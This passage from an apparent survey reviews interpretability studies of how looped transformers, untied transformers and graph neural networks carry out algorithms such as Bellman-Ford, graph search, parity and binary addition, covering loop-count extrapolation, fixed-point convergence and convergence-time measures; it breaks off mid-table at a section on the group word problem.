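The strongest evidence for Bellman-Ford inside a trained network comes from a smaller experiment in *MINAR* (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning). The paper's method searches for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for a network's behaviour. *MINAR* applies this method to a two-layer graph neural network trained to output the distances that Bellman-Ford gives after two rounds. The training set contained a few graphs of up to six nodes, some of which started partway through a run of the algorithm. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed unnecessary connections towards zero.

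To find the circuit, He and colleagues ran the network on ordinary graphs and on corrupted copies, in which every road had length zero and the initial values of the start and the other nodes were swapped. They scored each connection by estimating how much the output would change if that connection carried its value from the corrupted run. The estimate multiplies the change in the connection's value by the gradient of the loss, which takes much less computation than patching all 18,240 connections one by one. The method then adds complete paths from input to output, starting with the highest scores, so that the circuit can run on its own.

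The circuit has ten connections, the minimum that earlier theory had predicted. By itself, it had an error of 0.0545 on test graphs of up to 200 nodes, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. When He and colleagues removed these ten connections and kept the rest, the error rose to more than 21,000. Four more training runs produced circuits that used different neurons but worked the same way.

In the main version of the experiment, each node can include its own old estimate when it takes the minimum. The arithmetic is easier to see in a version without that option, where the network has to compare the old estimate with the best new one in its MLP. He and colleagues found that the weights approximately implement $\min(a,b) = a - \phi(a-b)$, a formula someone could also use to set the weights by hand. Training can therefore find at least this part of a hand-written construction, whereas Back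 de Luca and Fountoulakis could not recover the sudden if-then jumps.

This is good evidence that the network computes Bellman-Ford, but the network is not a looped transformer. Its two layers have separate weights, so it never had to learn one step and reuse it. Its designers also helped it a great deal by letting messages travel only along roads, making each layer take a minimum over neighbours, and matching the number of layers to the number of rounds. Neither He and colleagues nor the studies with hints trained a looped transformer on shortest paths and examined it loop by loop, so their results do not show whether such a model would follow Bellman-Ford's rounds.

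He and colleagues trained a similar network to compute distances and to mark reachable nodes by breadth-first search, and analysed it with the same tools. Its markings were 100 per cent correct, but the circuit they found contains no separate breadth-first search. To decide whether a node is reachable, the network multiplies its internal distance for that node by about −0.29 and adds 2.65, so short distances give a positive score and the very large number that stands for infinity gives a negative one. This shortcut works well even on large test graphs, so they could not have detected it from accuracy alone. It may also help explain why learning the two tasks together was so useful in the earlier work.

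### Graph search in untied transformers

Untied transformers, whose layers do not share weights, show how attention processes graphs when trained without step supervision. Weight tying cannot explain any match between their layers and the steps of an algorithm.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found such a match. They gave a six-layer transformer a list of the links in a 16-node tree and trained it to write the path from the root to a goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of unseen trees. Before it can write the first node after the root, it has to find the branch that leads to the goal, which it does by following the links upward from the goal.

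Suppose the path is 2 → 5 → 7 → 9, with root 2 and goal 9. The first layer stores each link at the position of its lower node and copies the goal to the last position. The second layer finds the link that ends in 9 and fetches 9's parent, 7. The third layer fetches 5, which is a child of the root and therefore the next node to write. Each layer after the first can climb one link, so six layers can climb five links.

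Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree, one with the same node at the height the head should have reached. If the head passes on only that node's identity, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five links, the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance. Their analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves upwards, though they saw similar behaviour with other orders.

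So a transformer can perform one step per layer without sharing any weights between layers. On longer paths, the same model does not keep to one step per layer. It also climbs from other nodes, stores these partial paths at positions whose original content it no longer needs, and joins them at the end. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored partial paths with those from other trees after the fourth layer. This had no effect on paths of up to four links, little on paths of five, and a considerable effect on longer ones. The last two layers also use a cruder rule that favours children of the current node which have children of their own.

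In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues studied a six-layer transformer on graphs with one-way links and no cycles. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. Their analysis suggests that the model searches from every node at once. Each node's vector records a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer can merge that set with the set of one of its farthest members. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. The sets can double in size with each layer, much as in pointer doubling.

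Saparov and colleagues checked this by changing individual attention weights to find the ones that mattered, then using patching to work out what information each depended on. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path through to the final output. This held for almost all the inputs they examined, but not in an untrained control network.

The model did not double its reach in every layer, however. Many merges combined smaller sets than the layer had available. Saparov and colleagues point out that training did not favour larger merges, because the model had more layers than it needed. So although the model uses a recognisable algorithm, its layers don't each perform a fixed number of steps. The same could happen in a looped transformer with more loops than it needs. Saparov and colleagues did not train any looped transformers, but they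 suggest them as one way to make search easier to learn, since their own models had increasing trouble with larger graphs and adding parameters did not help.

*Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a method with no search steps inside the network. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of three to ten nodes, where every link had the same length. They found "no evidence" of dynamic programming, the family of methods, including Bellman-Ford, that builds an answer from the answers to smaller problems.

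Instead, the first layer seems to place every link on a kind of map. The map resembles one calculated from a matrix that records which links meet at a node, with some of the matrix's eigenvectors as coordinates. For one model, the correlation between distances on the two maps was 0.92. Links that are close in the graph tend to be close on such a map. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to the links that touch the current node and others to the links that touch the target. The model can then choose the link from the current node that lies closest to the target's links on the map, output the node it leads to, and repeat from there.

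Cohen and colleagues wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of test cases, compared with 99.42 per cent for the transformer. The procedure is therefore accurate enough to explain the transformer's performance, but this does not show that the transformer uses it, and they did not patch the map to see whether the answers changed. They did correctly predict that a model with too few dimensions for the full map would fail to learn the task. The map needs about as many dimensions as the graph has links, and a ten-node graph can have 45. Models with 64 or more dimensions learned the task and a model with 32 did not, although it could learn when the graphs had at most 25 links. A general shortage of capacity could also explain these results.

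Here the sequence of steps appears in the written path, while the hidden state holds a map of the whole graph. A looped transformer using this method could compute the map gradually by averaging between neighbouring links in every loop, a standard way to approximate eigenvectors. All the coordinates would improve together, with no search frontier, so a probe for Bellman-Ford's distances after each loop would target the wrong quantities.

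### Search over a series of thought vectors

More recently, Cheng and Zhang (2026) did find a search that advances as the same weights run repeatedly, but not in a looped transformer. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, they trained small four-layer transformers that compute six "thought" vectors before they answer. The model's output at one position becomes the input at the next, so the recurrence runs along the sequence, whereas a looped transformer rewrites all its positions in every loop.

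The task was to decide which of two nodes has a route from a given start. Training used problems of three to six hops and scored no intermediate reasoning. The version that generalised best to 7–12 hops had to answer from the six thoughts alone, with no access to the original graph. (A model trained to write out proofs did worst on these longer problems, despite its step supervision.)

Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs that differed only at a chosen distance from the start, where they swapped two links so that the correct answer changed. Then they moved a thought vector from one run to the other and recomputed the later thoughts. Even early thoughts could transfer the other graph's answer when the swap was near the start, but only later thoughts could when it was farther away. This pattern fits a search that spreads outwards from the start. It is stronger evidence than a successful probe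 would be, because the test changes the answer itself.

However, one thought can cover more than one hop, which Cheng and Zhang call a "soft" search. With only six thoughts, the model could solve problems of up to 12 hops, and its accuracy barely changed when they gave it five or seven thoughts instead. The model's four layers also process the graph while it reads the prompt, and later thoughts can use the results, so some of the work may happen before the first thought, as it can in a looped model's prelude.

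## Changing the number of loops on addition, parity, sorting and mazes

A looped network can run for more loops at test time than in training, so researchers can test whether its loops correspond to the steps of an algorithm without access to the hidden state. They train the network on short problems, then give it longer ones and vary the number of loops. If each loop carries out a step of an algorithm, the network should solve the longer problems when it gets more loops and fail when it does not.

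### Longer strings, larger mazes and overthinking

The early experiments used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines a position only with its immediate neighbours. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained looped versions of these networks to compute prefix sums. For every position in a string of bits, the output is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd. After training on 32-bit strings, networks with 9 to 11 loops solved 25 to 35 per cent of 40-bit strings, and extra loops at test time raised this to more than 90 per cent. The best untied network, from depths of up to 528 layers, solved 53 per cent.

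In a typical run, the early bits of the output settled first and the last ones settled in loop 11. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared this to a simple program that works through the string from left to right. This is a clear frontier, but it advances three or four bits per loop, partly because of the network's design. The block has four layers, so information can travel at most four positions per loop. Even counting the outer layers, the last of 40 bits cannot depend on the first before loop 9. Attention does not limit how far information can travel per loop in this way, so a looped transformer need not show the same frontier.

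The team also trained networks on mazes of 9×9 cells and tested them on mazes of 13×13 cells. Networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 loops and more than 70 per cent when run for 25. Extra loops could also make the output worse. In one example, the output showed two possible routes after loop 4 and the correct one after loops 7 and 8, but some pixels flipped to the wrong value in loop 9.

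Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this problem "overthinking". To prevent it, they added input injection, which they call recall, and a progressive loss. For the progressive loss, they ran the network for a random number of loops, treated the resulting state as a new starting point, and scored the answer after a random number of further loops. This discourages the network from learning an operation that works only in, say, loop 5.

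Networks with both recall and the progressive loss, trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 loops, solved 97 per cent of 512-bit strings after about 200 loops, while networks with neither solved none. Recall alone reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many loops, so two networks with the same design and accuracy can complete different numbers of steps per loop. On 59×59 mazes, accuracy was 83 per cent with recall alone and 97 per cent with the progressive loss added.

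Bansal and colleagues also flipped one input bit partway through a run, after the network had solved a 48-bit string, and counted the loops it needed to correct its answer. A flipped bit reverses every output from that position onwards. The number of loops fell linearly as the flipped bit got closer to the end of the string, as one would expect if the correction travels along the string at a constant speed. This is better evidence of stepwise computation than accuracy on long strings.

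The maze networks could also recover when the team replaced their hidden state with zeros, or with the state from a different maze, a property related to what later work calls path independence. (The Bellman-Ford rule given earlier would not always recover in this way, because a node never gives up an estimate that is too low.)

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, looked for a known algorithm behind these maze results. Their best candidate was dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends cell by cell until only the route from start to goal is left. The network gave the same output as dead-end filling on 98.8 per cent of 143,000 test mazes. It also made the same mistakes, such as leaving a circular route in the answer because a circle has no dead end to fill.

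However, every maze in the original training set started in a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, and extra loops did not help. Dead-end filling would have solved these mazes, so the network had learned something close to the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. Tests on larger mazes of the original kind would never have revealed the difference. The 98.8 per cent figure is also based only on finished answers. A stricter test would check whether the network has ruled out the same cells as dead-end filling after each round.

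### One loop per digit

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on transformers in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*. They chose tasks that a program can solve by repeating one simple operation that can be written in RASP-L. RASP-L is a small programming language for computations that a fixed-depth transformer can perform and tends to learn in a form that works for inputs of any length. It has no loops, so the looped transformer has to provide the repetition.

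They wrote programs for three tasks. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ, and AND gives 1 if both are 1.

| Task | Repeated operation | Repetitions for length $n$ | Layers in the trained block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | Shift the input one place and XOR it with the answer so far | $n$ | 1 |
| Copying | Shift the input one place | $n$ | 2 |
| Binary addition | XOR and AND the two rows, then shift one of them | $n+1$ | 3 |

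The parity program reads the string 1101 from right to left, so its running answer is 1, 1, 0 and finally 1. Fan and colleagues also trained models to multiply, to count the 1s in a string and to list the distinct symbols in a sequence.

Training used final-answer supervision, with $n$ loops for a problem of length $n$. It began with the shortest problems and covered lengths from 1 to 19. The model had input injection but no position codes. Mixing lengths had an effect similar to step supervision, because a 12-digit problem trains the block to produce an answer after 12 loops, and an 11-digit problem trains the same weights to produce one after 11. Fan and colleagues expected this to favour an operation that the block can repeat indefinitely.

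The looped models generalised well to longer inputs. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on parity beyond 40 digits, and on addition and copying with inputs ten digits longer than any in training. Ordinary transformers that write their answer one token at a time failed on those addition and copying inputs, even though they were 20 times as deep as the looped block. Models with a fixed number of loops generally did worse than models whose number of loops grew with the input.

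These results show that the block learned something reusable, but they are weaker evidence that it processes one digit per loop. Fan and colleagues chose the number of loops to match their programs, and a model that finished early could have used the remaining loops to preserve its answer.

The programs also imply what should happen if the model runs for too long. In the parity program, extra loops bring in only zeros, so the answer should stay the same. In the copying and addition programs, each extra loop should push the answer one place too far. Instead, the trained addition and copying models kept the correct answer for some time after reaching it, while the parity models did not. Training never scored the extra loops, so a model could follow a program up to the last scored loop and depart from it afterwards, but the trained models were not exact copies of the programs. The addition and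 copying models also learned to hold an answer without being directly trained to, whereas *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) encourages this by scoring the output over a range of loops.

Looping does not guarantee generalisation to harder problems. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), a similar looped transformer learned to evaluate nested expressions with one or two levels of brackets. With learned position codes, it scored at least 98 per cent on each of three tasks at two levels, but 10, 55 and 37 per cent at three levels, even though the researchers supplied the correct depth. Two training depths may be too few for the effect Fan and colleagues describe, since the block could learn to handle each depth separately.

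### Two ways to add 0111 and 0001

In decimal, this sum is 7 + 1. It is awkward in binary because the 1 carried from the last column passes through every other column. A serial method can store two rows, a partial sum and the carries it has yet to add. In each loop, XOR gives the new partial sum, and AND, shifted one place to the left, gives the new carries. (Fan and colleagues' program shifts the partial sum to the right instead, which has the same effect.)

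| After loop | Partial sum | Carries still to add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0111 | 0001 |
| 1 | 0110 | 0010 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1000 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

The carry moves one column per loop, and the answer, 1000, appears after the fourth loop. Adding 1111 and 0001 takes a fifth, so the program needs $n+1$ repetitions.

Computer hardware often uses carry lookahead. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* explains the classical method before adapting it to quantum computers. Each column has one of three statuses: two 1s generate a carry, two 0s stop one, and a 0 and a 1 propagate whatever carry arrives from the right. Neighbouring columns can therefore combine their statuses into a single group status before the incoming carries are known, and neighbouring groups can combine in the same way. If the left-hand group propagates, the combined group takes the status of the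 right-hand group. Otherwise it takes the status of the left-hand group.

| Column | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Status of the column | stop | propagate | propagate | generate |
| After round 1 (up to two columns) | stop | propagate | generate | generate |
| After round 2 (up to four columns) | stop | generate | generate | generate |

After two rounds, every carry is known. The 1s, 2s and 4s columns each produce a carry into the column to their left, and a final XOR turns these carries into the answer 1000. Each group doubles in width every round, as in pointer doubling, so 64 digits take six rounds and the final XOR, while the serial method can take 65 loops.

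If a model has enough loops for both serial carrying and lookahead, its accuracy doesn't show which one it uses. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a 30-digit sum received 30 loops, six times as many as lookahead needs for its rounds. Reducing the number of loops would help only with carefully chosen numbers. Fan and colleagues drew their digits at random, and in random 30-digit sums the longest carry typically travels only about four columns, so even a serial method could settle most of the carries within a few loops. Sums such as 0111…1 + 1 would be a much better test. On these, a serial model should need another loop for every extra digit, while a lookahead model should need one only when the number of digits doubles.

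### A four-state cycle on parity

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of a parity model with a one-layer block, trained in much the same way as Fan and colleagues' models. The model was trained on strings of up to 21 digits and scored 100 per cent on strings of 40.

Their method, step-decomposed influence, builds on an older one called TracIn, which estimates how much training on one example, $z$, helped the model with another, $z'$. TracIn compares the gradients of the two losses at several points during training. If the gradients point in similar directions, a training update that reduces the loss on $z$ also tends to reduce it on $z'$. In a looped model, the gradient for the shared weights is a sum with one term, $\phi_t$, for each loop $t$. Kaissis and colleagues keep these terms separate:

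$$I_t(z,z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla \ell(w_k; z)\cdot \phi_t(w_k; z'),$$

where $w_k$ are the weights saved at point $k$, $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. The values of $I_t$ for all loops add up to the original TracIn score.

For the 40-digit string 0101…, this influence rose and fell every four loops. The hidden state at the answer position followed the same four-loop cycle, moving through four clusters in a nearly fixed order. Kaissis and colleagues then replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigns a parity to each cluster. They built the table from alternating strings only, and it gave the right answer for all the other alternating strings they tried and for about 93 per cent of the ordinary 40-digit test set.

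A model that takes in one bit per loop would produce exactly this cycle. From right to left, the bits repeat the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and the running parity repeats 1, 1, 0, 0, so the two together go through four combinations in a fixed order. If the model took in two bits per loop, the parity would flip every time and the cycle would have length two. An internal clock unrelated to the input could also produce the cycle, but the 93 per cent score makes this unlikely. All the test strings had the same length, so a clock would have stopped at the same point for each of them and the table would have been right only about half the time.

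This is the best evidence so far that a looped transformer has learned one step per loop under final-answer supervision, though the loop budget was a strong hint. The evidence would be stronger if the cycle had length two on strings of 1s, as this account predicts. Activation patching could test the account more directly, since moving the state from a run with odd running parity into one with even running parity should reverse the final answer. Kaissis and colleagues treat step-decomposed influence as a way to generate hypotheses, because similar gradients do not prove that a training example caused a behaviour.

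Kaissis and colleagues also applied the method to a looped chat model with 328 million parameters. On school mathematics problems, the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the total influence, however many loops the model ran. They suggest that the model may keep count of its loops. Another possibility is that gradients shrink as they pass backwards through the loops, which would make the last loops look important whatever they compute.

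Looped transformers can learn parity with far fewer loops than bits. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), models with six loops learned parity on strings of 1 to 40 bits, and most versions came close to perfect accuracy. Six rounds are just enough to combine 40 bits in pairs, but the models may have used another method. They remained uncertain for more loops on longer strings, which fits pairwise combination but would also fit gradual refinement.

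### Sorting

There appears to be no loop-by-loop study of a looped transformer trained to sort. Sorting is also a poor test of whether loops are necessary, because Fan and colleagues list it among the tasks that transformers can learn at any length without looping.

The closest evidence comes from untied transformers. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that the same two-layer architecture, trained on the same task, learns either a single-stage or a two-stage method, depending on the random seed. In the two-stage method, the layers specialise in gaps of different sizes between tokens. Without hints, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's graph neural networks did not sort element by element. For now, any claim that a looped transformer sorts one step at a time would have to rest on its accuracy, which is compatible with all of these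 methods.

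## Convergence to a fixed point and how it hides earlier steps

Fan and colleagues' addition models kept giving the right sum for some time after reaching it, although nobody had directly trained them to. This fits the refinement account, in which each loop improves a rough answer until nothing is left to change. But a model that settles may still have worked in steps, as Bellman-Ford does before its distances stop changing.

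### Networks defined by where they settle

In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai, Kolter and Koltun made the fixed point itself the network's output. Their network has no set number of layers. It searches for a state $z^*$ that satisfies

$$z^* = f(z^*; x),$$

where $x$ is the input. Repeating the block is one way to find such a state, but general root-finding methods, such as Newton's or Broyden's, can get there faster.

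The road network shows what disappears in the process. With S fixed at 0, the correct distances solve three equations:

$$A = \min(4,\ B+2,\ C+1), \quad B = \min(1,\ A+2,\ C+5), \quad C = \min(A+1,\ B+5).$$

The solution is A = 3, B = 1 and C = 4. C's temporary estimate of 5 does not appear in the equations, and a solver doesn't have to produce it to find the solution. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that a fixed-point equation involves only the endpoint, not the path to it.

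*The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (2024) applies this idea to graph neural networks trained on textbook algorithms. Many of those algorithms leave their output unchanged once they have found the solution, so a network can search for that state directly. It doesn't have to match each pass to one step of the algorithm, and it may need fewer passes. A follow-up, *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), reports that such networks perform competitively with ones that require more computation.

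A related property is path independence, the tendency to converge to the same final behaviour from any starting state, given enough loops. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) found that more path-independent equilibrium models did better on problems harder than those in training. This generalisation improved when they promoted path independence and worsened when they penalised it.

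But path independence doesn't show whether a model works in steps. Two versions of Bellman-Ford both proceed round by round, and only one is path independent. The original rule is not, because estimates can only fall. If each node's update leaves out its own old estimate, as in the three equations above, repeated rounds reach the right distances from any starting values.

### Training looped transformers to settle

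In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues tried to train looped transformers to converge to a fixed point. The task was linear regression on examples given in the prompt, as in Gatmiry and colleagues' analysis, but the model was an ordinary one-layer transformer block with unconstrained weights. In the main setting, it ran for 20 loops, and the training loss covered its predictions from the last 15. This discourages the model from reaching the answer in one loop and losing it in the next.

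When trained with enough loops, the models settled before the last trained loop and stayed stable afterwards. Models trained with too few loops could diverge when run for longer, and a model without input injection also diverged.

Yang and colleagues also trained probes to read two quantities from the hidden state: the least-squares solution and $X^\top y$, which determines the first step of gradient descent. The probes became steadily more accurate from loop to loop, whereas in a 12-layer untied transformer they were most accurate around the tenth layer. Either refinement or exact gradient descent could produce the steady improvement across loops. To tell them apart, one would need to probe for gradient descent's successive estimates, $w_1$, $w_2$ and so on, which can be calculated in advance for a given step size.

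When the team tripled the size of the inputs, the looped model did worse than the untied one. They concluded that the looped model had not found an algorithm that works for every input distribution. That conclusion is fair, but gradient descent with a fixed step size has the same weakness, so a model could fail this test because it runs gradient descent exactly. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the average of $x_i^2$ was 0.8 and each loop multiplied the error by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Tripling the inputs raises that average to 7.2, so each loop multiplies the error by −6.2 and the estimates diverge.

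Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains mathematically why input injection matters. Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, and $e$ is the injected input. The rule $h \to 0.5h$ always settles at 0, whatever the input was, while $h \to 0.5h + e$ settles at $2e$. In larger models without injection, the fixed points are isolated for almost all choices of weights, so the input can only select one of a predetermined set of endpoints. With injection, the endpoint can move smoothly as the input changes.

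Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers on sudoku, chess and prefix sums with at most 30 loops, then ran them for 500. The prefix-sum models were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit ones. Models without injection solved none of the long strings, while the best configuration with injection averaged 99.9 per cent.

These prefix-sum models also show that a stable answer can come out of a long sequential computation. Each position could attend only within a window of five positions, so information travelled at most four positions per loop. The last of 512 bits could not depend on the first before loop 128, yet the answers were still right after loop 500. (The narrow window forces this, as locality did in the convolutional networks.)

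Settling also doesn't mean that the answer is right. Labovich checked convergence on five sudoku puzzles for each of 16 configurations. One configuration settled on four of the five but solved none of the hard test puzzles. The most accurate configuration solved 37 per cent of the hard puzzles but settled on only two of the five. The sample is tiny, but the results fit Labovich's view that stable, input-dependent fixed points are necessary but not sufficient for reliable extrapolation.

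### What the contraction assumption allows

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) applies the fixed-point view to language models as well, arguing that a looped language model is a truncated fixed-point iterator whose state after $T$ loops approximates the state $y^*$ it would reach if it ran forever.

Their proof assumes that the block is a contraction, at least within some region. This means that one loop brings any two states in the region closer together, by a factor of $L < 1$ or better, and never moves a state out of the region. If the starting state $y_0$ also lies there, then

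$$\lVert y_T - y^* \rVert \le L^T \lVert y_0 - y^* \rVert.$$

With $L = 0.5$, four loops leave at most about 6 per cent of the original distance to $y^*$. With $L = 0.9$, they may leave 66 per cent, so the result may be a poor approximation to $y^*$.

If a map isn't a contraction, it can have a fixed point that repeating the map may not converge to. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) separates the existence of a fixed point from convergence to it. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous map of a closed, bounded, convex region into itself has a fixed point, but it doesn't guarantee that repeating the map leads there. For example, rotating a disc by a quarter turn leaves the centre in place, but repeating the rotation never brings any other point closer to the centre.

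Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad acknowledge that a trained block need not be a contraction. They say the condition generally held in their experiments, but they trained their own models by solving for a fixed point. They add that ordinary training with a fixed number of loops does not inherently favor contraction, since a model may reach the right answer at the last loop even if one more loop would move it away. For existing looped language models, they rely on Blayney and colleagues' finding that the states of most tokens eventually settle.

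Even where the assumption holds, the loops can still carry out steps. In one example, four positions all start at 0. In each loop, the first becomes 1, and every other position becomes 1 plus half of its left-hand neighbour's old value. This rule is a contraction with $L = 0.5$ (measuring distance by the largest difference at any position).

| After loop | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
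|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | **1** | **1.5** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | **1** | **1.5** | **1.75** | 1.75 |
| 4 | **1** | **1.5** | **1.75** | **1.875** |

The bold values are final. Each loop finalizes the value at the next position to the right and brings the values beyond it closer to their final values, so the same process is both refinement and a sequence of steps.

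Contraction would also justify the memory-saving shortcut in Huginn's training. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) shows that backpropagating through only the last few loops of a contractive model gives nearly the right gradient, and that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of loops included. In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's models, an unlooped network supplies the starting state. During training, it learned to produce a state so close to the fixed point that they could remove the loops at test time with little loss.

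### Why late loops look alike

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues show that two common tests for algorithmic steps stop working once a model has settled at a fixed point. One test skips a loop and checks whether the answer changes. The other compares successive loops to see whether they do different things.

Write one loop as $G(h) = F(h, e)$, with the input $e$ held fixed, and suppose that the state reaches a fixed point $h^*$ at loop $\tau^*$. Because $G(h^*) = h^*$, applying $G$ again gives

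$$G(G(h^*)) = G(h^*) = h^*,$$

and so on for any number of loops. Skipping some of the remaining loops therefore costs nothing. Successive states are identical, so any measure of their similarity gives a perfect score. The Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change to the state would affect the next state, is also the same in every loop, because it depends only on the state at which one calculates it. All of this holds however the state reached $h^*$.

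When Bellman-Ford runs for ten rounds on the small road network, the distances are final after round 3. Leaving out round 9 has no effect, and neither does leaving out round 2, because every round applies the same rule and nine rounds are still more than enough. If the algorithm ran for only three rounds, leaving one out would give C a distance of 5 instead of 4. So in a model without loop markers, the skip test only measures how many more loops the model runs than it needs. It can't show that the earlier loops were not steps.

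In real models, the state rarely stops changing altogether, but the argument still holds approximately. If each late loop changes the state only slightly and the block is a contraction in that region, skipping one of these loops also has only a small effect.

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on prefix parity and on adding 1 to a binary number. All scored 100 per cent at the lengths used in training, but between 0 and 100 per cent on longer inputs. Skipping one loop preserved every correct answer in all 50 models that solved enough longer inputs to be tested this way. Each similarity measure correlated at most weakly with performance on longer inputs. In the last third of the loops, the hidden states changed by less than 1 per cent per loop. This is consistent with convergence to a fixed point, though the team did not verify that the models were contractions.

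### Convergence time

To see the earlier loops, Zhang and colleagues measure when each part of the answer becomes final. They apply early readout after every loop. For an input of length $n$ that the model solves correctly, the convergence time at position $i$ is

$$\tau(n,i) = \min\{k : \hat y_i^{\,t} = \hat y_i^{\,T} \text{ for all } t \ge k\},$$

where $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the decoded answer at position $i$ after loop $t$, and $T$ is the last loop. In the Bellman-Ford example, the convergence times are 1 for B, 2 for A and 3 for C.

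They then measure how the latest convergence time across all positions grows with input length. The numbers below are idealised.

| Growth | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | Likely process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | A shortcut, or refinement at a speed that does not depend on length |
| Logarithmic | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Combining results in pairs, as in carry lookahead |
| Linear | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | A frontier that moves one position per loop |

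A frontier that moves two positions per loop would also give linear growth, with a slope of 0.5. The decoded answer may stop changing some time after the computation has finished, so Zhang and colleagues make claims about a model's mechanism only where activation patching supports them.

To calibrate the measure, they trained models on parity with one new input bit arriving in each loop. A model cannot use a bit before it arrives, so the work has to be serial. As expected, the convergence time grew by 1.00 loops per extra bit.

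The calibration is less convincing for flat growth. The paper's introduction describes the shortcut controls as flat, but the parity models with a fixed budget of 12 loops had slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 over the narrow range of lengths they could solve. Their convergence time must eventually stop growing because it cannot exceed 12 loops, but the measurements do not show a flat line.

### Predicting which models handle longer inputs

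If early loops reveal how a model works, they should also help predict which models will work on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of 16 models, with the models in each set differing only in random seed. One set learned prefix parity. The other two learned to combine a list of shuffles and output the result so far at every position. The $S_4$ set used all 24 shuffles of four objects, and the $A_5$ set used 60 of the 120 shuffles of five.

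The team measured each model on inputs of up to 32 items, the longest used in training, then compared these measurements with its accuracy on longer inputs. Frontier speed is the number of positions solved per loop, and frontier completion is how much of a 32-item input the model solves within its normal number of loops. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1. With only 16 models, values between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

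| Measure | $S_4$ | $A_5$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier speed | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
| Frontier completion | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of successive Jacobians | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| Path independence | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

The best predictor in each set is an early-loop measure, and five of the nine correlations for the other measures are weak. The main exception is the $A_5$ set, where all three other measures predict generalisation quite well, but with a negative sign, so models whose loops looked more alike did worse. With many seeds, the model never learned to chain the $A_5$ shuffles, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity separates these collapsed models from those that are still computing. The negative correlation for path independence is the opposite of what Anil and colleagues found in equilibrium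 models, possibly because a collapsed model reaches the same useless state from every starting point.

This split between success and failure also makes the 0.90 correlation weaker evidence. Frontier completion nearly measures accuracy at length 32, so in the $A_5$ set it may mostly identify the models that learned the task. The 0.87 for frontier speed on $S_4$ is better evidence, because speed describes how a model works and not just whether it succeeds. The main text gives the longer test inputs as 64 and 128 items, but the appendix gives 32 and 64. If the appendix is right, the outcome includes accuracy at length 32, where the predictors were also measured, and this overlap would inflate the correlations.

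## Training choices that set how many steps a loop performs

The frontier moved at different speeds in Zhang and colleagues' 16 $S_4$ models, which differed only in random seed. The loop budget has a much larger effect. In the main experiments of *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, the frontier's speed depends mostly on the length of the training inputs divided by the number of loops the model gets for them.

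### Three ways to keep track of a shuffle

Combining a list of shuffles is called the group word problem. At every position, the model outputs the result so far, called the running product.

Suppose three cards are in the order ABC and we can shuffle them in two ways. "Swap" exchanges the first two cards, and "rotate" moves the last card to the front.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
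| Shuffle | swap | rotate | swap | rotate |
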